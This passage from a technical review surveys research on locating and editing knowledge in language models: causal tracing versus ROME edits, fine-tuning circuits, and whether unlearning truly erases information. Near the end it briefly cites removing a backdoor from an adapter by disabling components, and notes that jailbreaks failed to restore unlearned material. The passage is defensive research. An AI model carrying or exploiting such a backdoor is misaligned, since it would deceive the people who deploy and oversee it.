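The researchers then trained the edits instead of computing them from average activations. A rank-1 adapter restricted to the 16 selected heads learned to prefer true answers and did about as well as an adapter on all the heads. But adapters on the random heads that had seemed useless before often did just as well. They also trained edits at 24 randomly chosen single heads. Five of these edits matched the adapter on all the heads, and none of those five heads had a highly accurate probe.

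The other 19 heads did not match the unrestricted adapter, so some sites were better than others. That adapter was also a fairly modest benchmark, since it had rank 1 and covered only the attention output matrices. But if five of the 24 heads are each enough, success at one of them is not good evidence that truthfulness is located there.

The site can also affect how a model applies what it learns. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained adapters on the early, middle or late quarter of the layers in Llama-3.1-8B, or on all the layers. When they taught the model made-up words for familiar concepts, the early adapter answered 97.2% of direct and reworded questions correctly, compared with 99.7% for the full adapter. On questions that required using the words in new ways, the early adapter scored about 41% and the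 full adapter 85%.

With rules about when to take a certain action, late layers were slightly better for learning the action, while middle layers were much better for learning when not to take it (86% accuracy compared with 64%). The main patterns held when the adapters had about the same number of parameters. However, differences between models accounted for more of the variation in results (34%) than differences between the things learned (25%). Ramnauth and Scassellati say their results don't imply isolated modules for each kind of learning.

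### Tracing a fact and editing it

Research on individual facts provides a more direct test because it can locate a fact with one method and edit it with another. The standard method for locating facts, causal tracing, has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and record its activations and the probability of "Seattle".
2. Add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer recognises the subject.
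3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers. The share of the lost probability that returns is the tracing effect.

In this example, the noise lowered the probability from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring certain layers raised it to 0.5, their tracing effect would be 0.499/0.922, or about 0.54.

Meng and colleagues, who introduced causal tracing in 2022, averaged its results over many facts to choose a layer for their editing method, ROME. ROME replaces a fact by making a rank-1 update to the output matrix of one MLP block.

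Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work better where the tracing effect is stronger. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, edit success correlated with the tracing effect at −0.13, and at most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

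Part of the reason may be that ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the tracing effect had little variation to explain. But the researchers also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points.

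Edits often succeeded at layers where causal tracing had found little sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong addition at one layer can override what the others contribute. They don't dismiss causal tracing, which shows where activations carry a fact but not where a change to the weights would best replace it.

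In response, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the value of localisation depends on how it is done. Their main experiment edited which sports Gemma and Llama models with 7 to 9 billion weights associate with athletes. They trained probes to read each athlete's sport from the activations, and selected the MLP blocks in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, which apparently look up the sport. Causal tracing instead favoured the parts that turn the sport into an answer.

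The researchers fine-tuned a similar number of weights at the sites each method had chosen, to make the model name the wrong sport for certain athletes. They then asked about the same athletes in a multiple-choice format not used for editing. Models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. Hase and colleagues had also tested reworded prompts, but not such a large change of format.

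More recent findings are mixed. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that accept speech, edits worked better at sites with stronger tracing effects. However, it compared averages for a few combinations of layers and words, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, not necessarily from left to right. Tracing and editing both favoured MLP blocks in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject. But the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with those identified by tracing, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing edits directly.

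The best layer can also differ between facts. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) analysed 82 facts edited in English to find the layer where each edit came closest to the change needed for Hindi. That layer ranged from 4 to 24 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the most common layer was best for only 27 facts. Tracing can therefore suggest a region where edits tend to work, but it does not reliably identify the best layer for a particular fact.

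Which layers are best to edit also depends on the editing method. ROME normally edits fairly early layers, but in all five models that Ramnauth and Scassellati tested, adapters in late layers applied new facts to new questions better than adapters in early layers did.

### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Researchers can also compare how a model performs a task before and after fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues did this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), using small transformers whose capabilities they knew. They compiled programs directly into the weights of some models and trained others on artificial strings.

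Jain and colleagues used letter counting as one task. Suppose a model can count the a's in a string, and researchers fine-tune it to count b's, using strings that always contain three more b's than a's. The model can get every training example right by counting the a's and adding three, but this will fail on other strings. They call such a small addition to an existing capability a "wrapper".

They found that removing a few weights or neurons could make a fine-tuned model lose the new task and start doing the old one again. A linear probe could still read the old answers from the activations, and a few training steps on some of the original data revived the old behaviour. The removal test shows that the model needed those weights or neurons for the new task. The probe and the retraining suggest that the information for the old task was still there. Experiments with language models trained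 on simple children's stories supported these conclusions.

Jain and colleagues' definition of a capability makes it easier to show that one survives fine-tuning. They count a model as having a capability if a linear readout at some layer gives the right answer, even if the model never outputs it. Greenblatt and colleagues require a prompt that brings out the behaviour, and by that definition some of the fine-tuned models might have lost the capability. Jain and colleagues also used the low learning rates typical of fine-tuning, and heavier training could do more damage.

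In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a larger model, Llama-7B, and three fine-tuned versions of it. Each prompt listed the contents of seven boxes and then asked what one of them contained. To find the attention heads involved, the researchers took one path through the model at a time, replaced its activations with those from a scrambled prompt, and kept the paths where this hurt the answer most. This gave a circuit of 72 heads. They then tested the same 72 heads in all four models, replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with its average.

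| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored at most 1%, so the choice of heads matters. All the MLP blocks stayed active, however, so the 72 heads are not the whole mechanism.

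Prakash and colleagues emphasise that the base model's circuit retains at least 88% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. But the unmodified base model already reaches 80% of the accuracy of the two arithmetic models. LoRA fine-tuning improved accuracy by 16 points, and the original heads account for only 7 of these on their own. The researchers also searched for circuits in the arithmetic models and found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened the old circuit and added to it.

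The circuit worked in much the same way in all four models, by passing along the position of the correct box. Copying activations from the fine-tuned circuits into Llama-7B improved its answers, which is evidence that those activations carried information in a form the base model could already use. The improvement came mainly from better information about position.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Fine-tuning strengthened the existing components, and new components performed the same functions as the old ones.

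By contrast, *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning forms a new circuit by adding and deleting connections, mostly in the middle layers. But it defines the circuit as the 5% of connections with the highest importance scores, so a connection that rises just past this threshold counts as new even if its role has barely changed. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how each study defines a circuit. The base models in the entity-tracking and name-completion studies could already do their tasks before fine-tuning, so those results don't show what happens when training teaches a model a new capability.

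### Lower expression or lost information

Subtracting a task vector can make a behaviour rarer without removing the information behind it. Suppose a model responds to a feature through a weight of 3, and fine-tuning raises the weight to 4, which gives a task vector of 1. Subtracting this vector from the original weight with a scaling factor λ of 1 leaves a weight of 2, so the response is weaker. A λ of exactly 3 brings the weight to zero, and only then is the information removed. A λ of 5 leaves a weight of −2, so the model responds in reverse. Overshooting zero in this way may be why CLIP's accuracy on handwritten digits fell far below chance after subtraction.

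*Unmerge* counts an edit as real erasure only if the edited model matches one retrained without the data it is supposed to forget. Testing this for something a language model learned in pre-training would require repeating the pre-training without that data. Researchers therefore usually rely on indirect tests, such as probing the activations or briefly retraining the model to see whether the behaviour returns.

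In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested task-vector subtraction in two-layer networks small enough to inspect directly. The networks learned formulas of several clauses, answering "yes" if all the inputs in any one clause were on. The researchers tuned each removal method so that the network no longer detected a target clause but still detected the others. They then retrained the network and counted how many epochs (passes through the data) it took to detect the target clause 80% of the time, up to a limit of 60.

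| Removal method | Retrained on the target clause | Retrained on other clauses | Retrained on all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a task vector | 10 epochs | 14 epochs (17% of runs failed) | 10 epochs |
| Gradient ascent | 7 epochs | 37 epochs (54% failed) | 9 epochs |
| Distillation | 17 epochs | All failed | All failed |

In distillation, a new network learns to imitate the old one using only data that the researchers want to keep. The distilled network learned the target clause in 17 epochs without any earlier training on it, so recovery in 10 epochs after retraining on that clause is weak evidence that the information had survived. Recovery after retraining on other clauses is much stronger evidence, because that data could not have taught the network the missing clause.

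The weights show the same pattern. After subtraction, the weights for each clause pointed in nearly the same direction as before, with average cosine distances (1 minus the cosine) of 0.004 and 0.017 for the two kinds of neuron. During retraining, more than 90% of the weights' movement was along the line of the original edit. This measure doesn't show which way the weights moved along that line, but the return of the behaviour suggests that they were moving back. Kodama and colleagues leave open whether the findings apply to larger models.

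*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found that a language model, Yi-6B, easily recovered material it had unlearned through gradient ascent rather than task-vector subtraction. Unlearning lowered the model's score on the target material from 78.9 to about zero. Jailbreaks and examples in the prompt did not restore the score, but retraining raised it to 78.2. If the retraining data included the tested facts, the model may have learned them again.

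Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining their edited models on the true sports of half of the edited athletes and testing them on the other half. Knowing one athlete's sport is little help in predicting another's, so the model can't easily learn the test answers from the training half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the original answers after edits at sites chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits at the lookup layers. Guessing among the three sports would be right about a third of the time, so if the 20% is raw accuracy, it is no evidence that any of the information survived.

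The researchers also trained probes on athletes whose sports they had not edited, then applied them to the edited athletes, so the probes couldn't have memorised the answers. After edits based on causal tracing, the probes still identified the original sport in early layers with almost 100% accuracy, but their accuracy was much lower after edits at the lookup layers. This is less surprising than it seems, because the researchers had used probes to choose those layers. The retraining test doesn't have this problem, but it was informative only for this set of facts. On the other tasks, the original answers came back too easily or hardly at all, whichever site the researchers had edited.

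When a developer subtracts several task vectors, a later subtraction can also partly undo an earlier one. *CATA* (2026) identifies this as one reason forgotten knowledge returns. Suppose the first vector is (1, 0) and the second is (−0.8, 0.6). Subtracting the first moves the weights by (−1, 0), but subtracting both moves them by (−0.2, −0.6), which leaves only a fifth of the original movement along the first vector. The knowledge's return therefore doesn't prove that it had survived in the edited weights, since the second subtraction helped restore it.

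### Selective edits

A small site can be useful for editing even if other sites would also work. ROME changes a fact by updating a single matrix, and Wang and Veitch made a model more truthful by editing a single head. TaLoS reduces interference by training only the weights the base model is least sensitive to, and it does this without locating any capability.

Disabling a site can also have selective effects. Masiak and colleagues removed a backdoor from a TopKLoRA adapter by disabling components, with almost no other damage. This is good evidence that the backdoor needed those components and that the tested instruction-following did not. Ordinary training doesn't necessarily separate behaviours so neatly, since the directions that Ponkshe and colleagues tested affected both safety and maths.

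Restricting an edit to a well-chosen site can also limit its side effects. Guo and colleagues found that edits at the lookup layers spread slightly less to similar facts than edits elsewhere. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiment with made-up words, the early adapter correctly handled 68% of similar-looking prompts where the new meaning did not apply, compared with 40% for the adapter on all layers. But it was also much worse at using the words in new ways. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest trying adapters at a few depths before choosing one, which a developer can do without knowing where the model stores anything.
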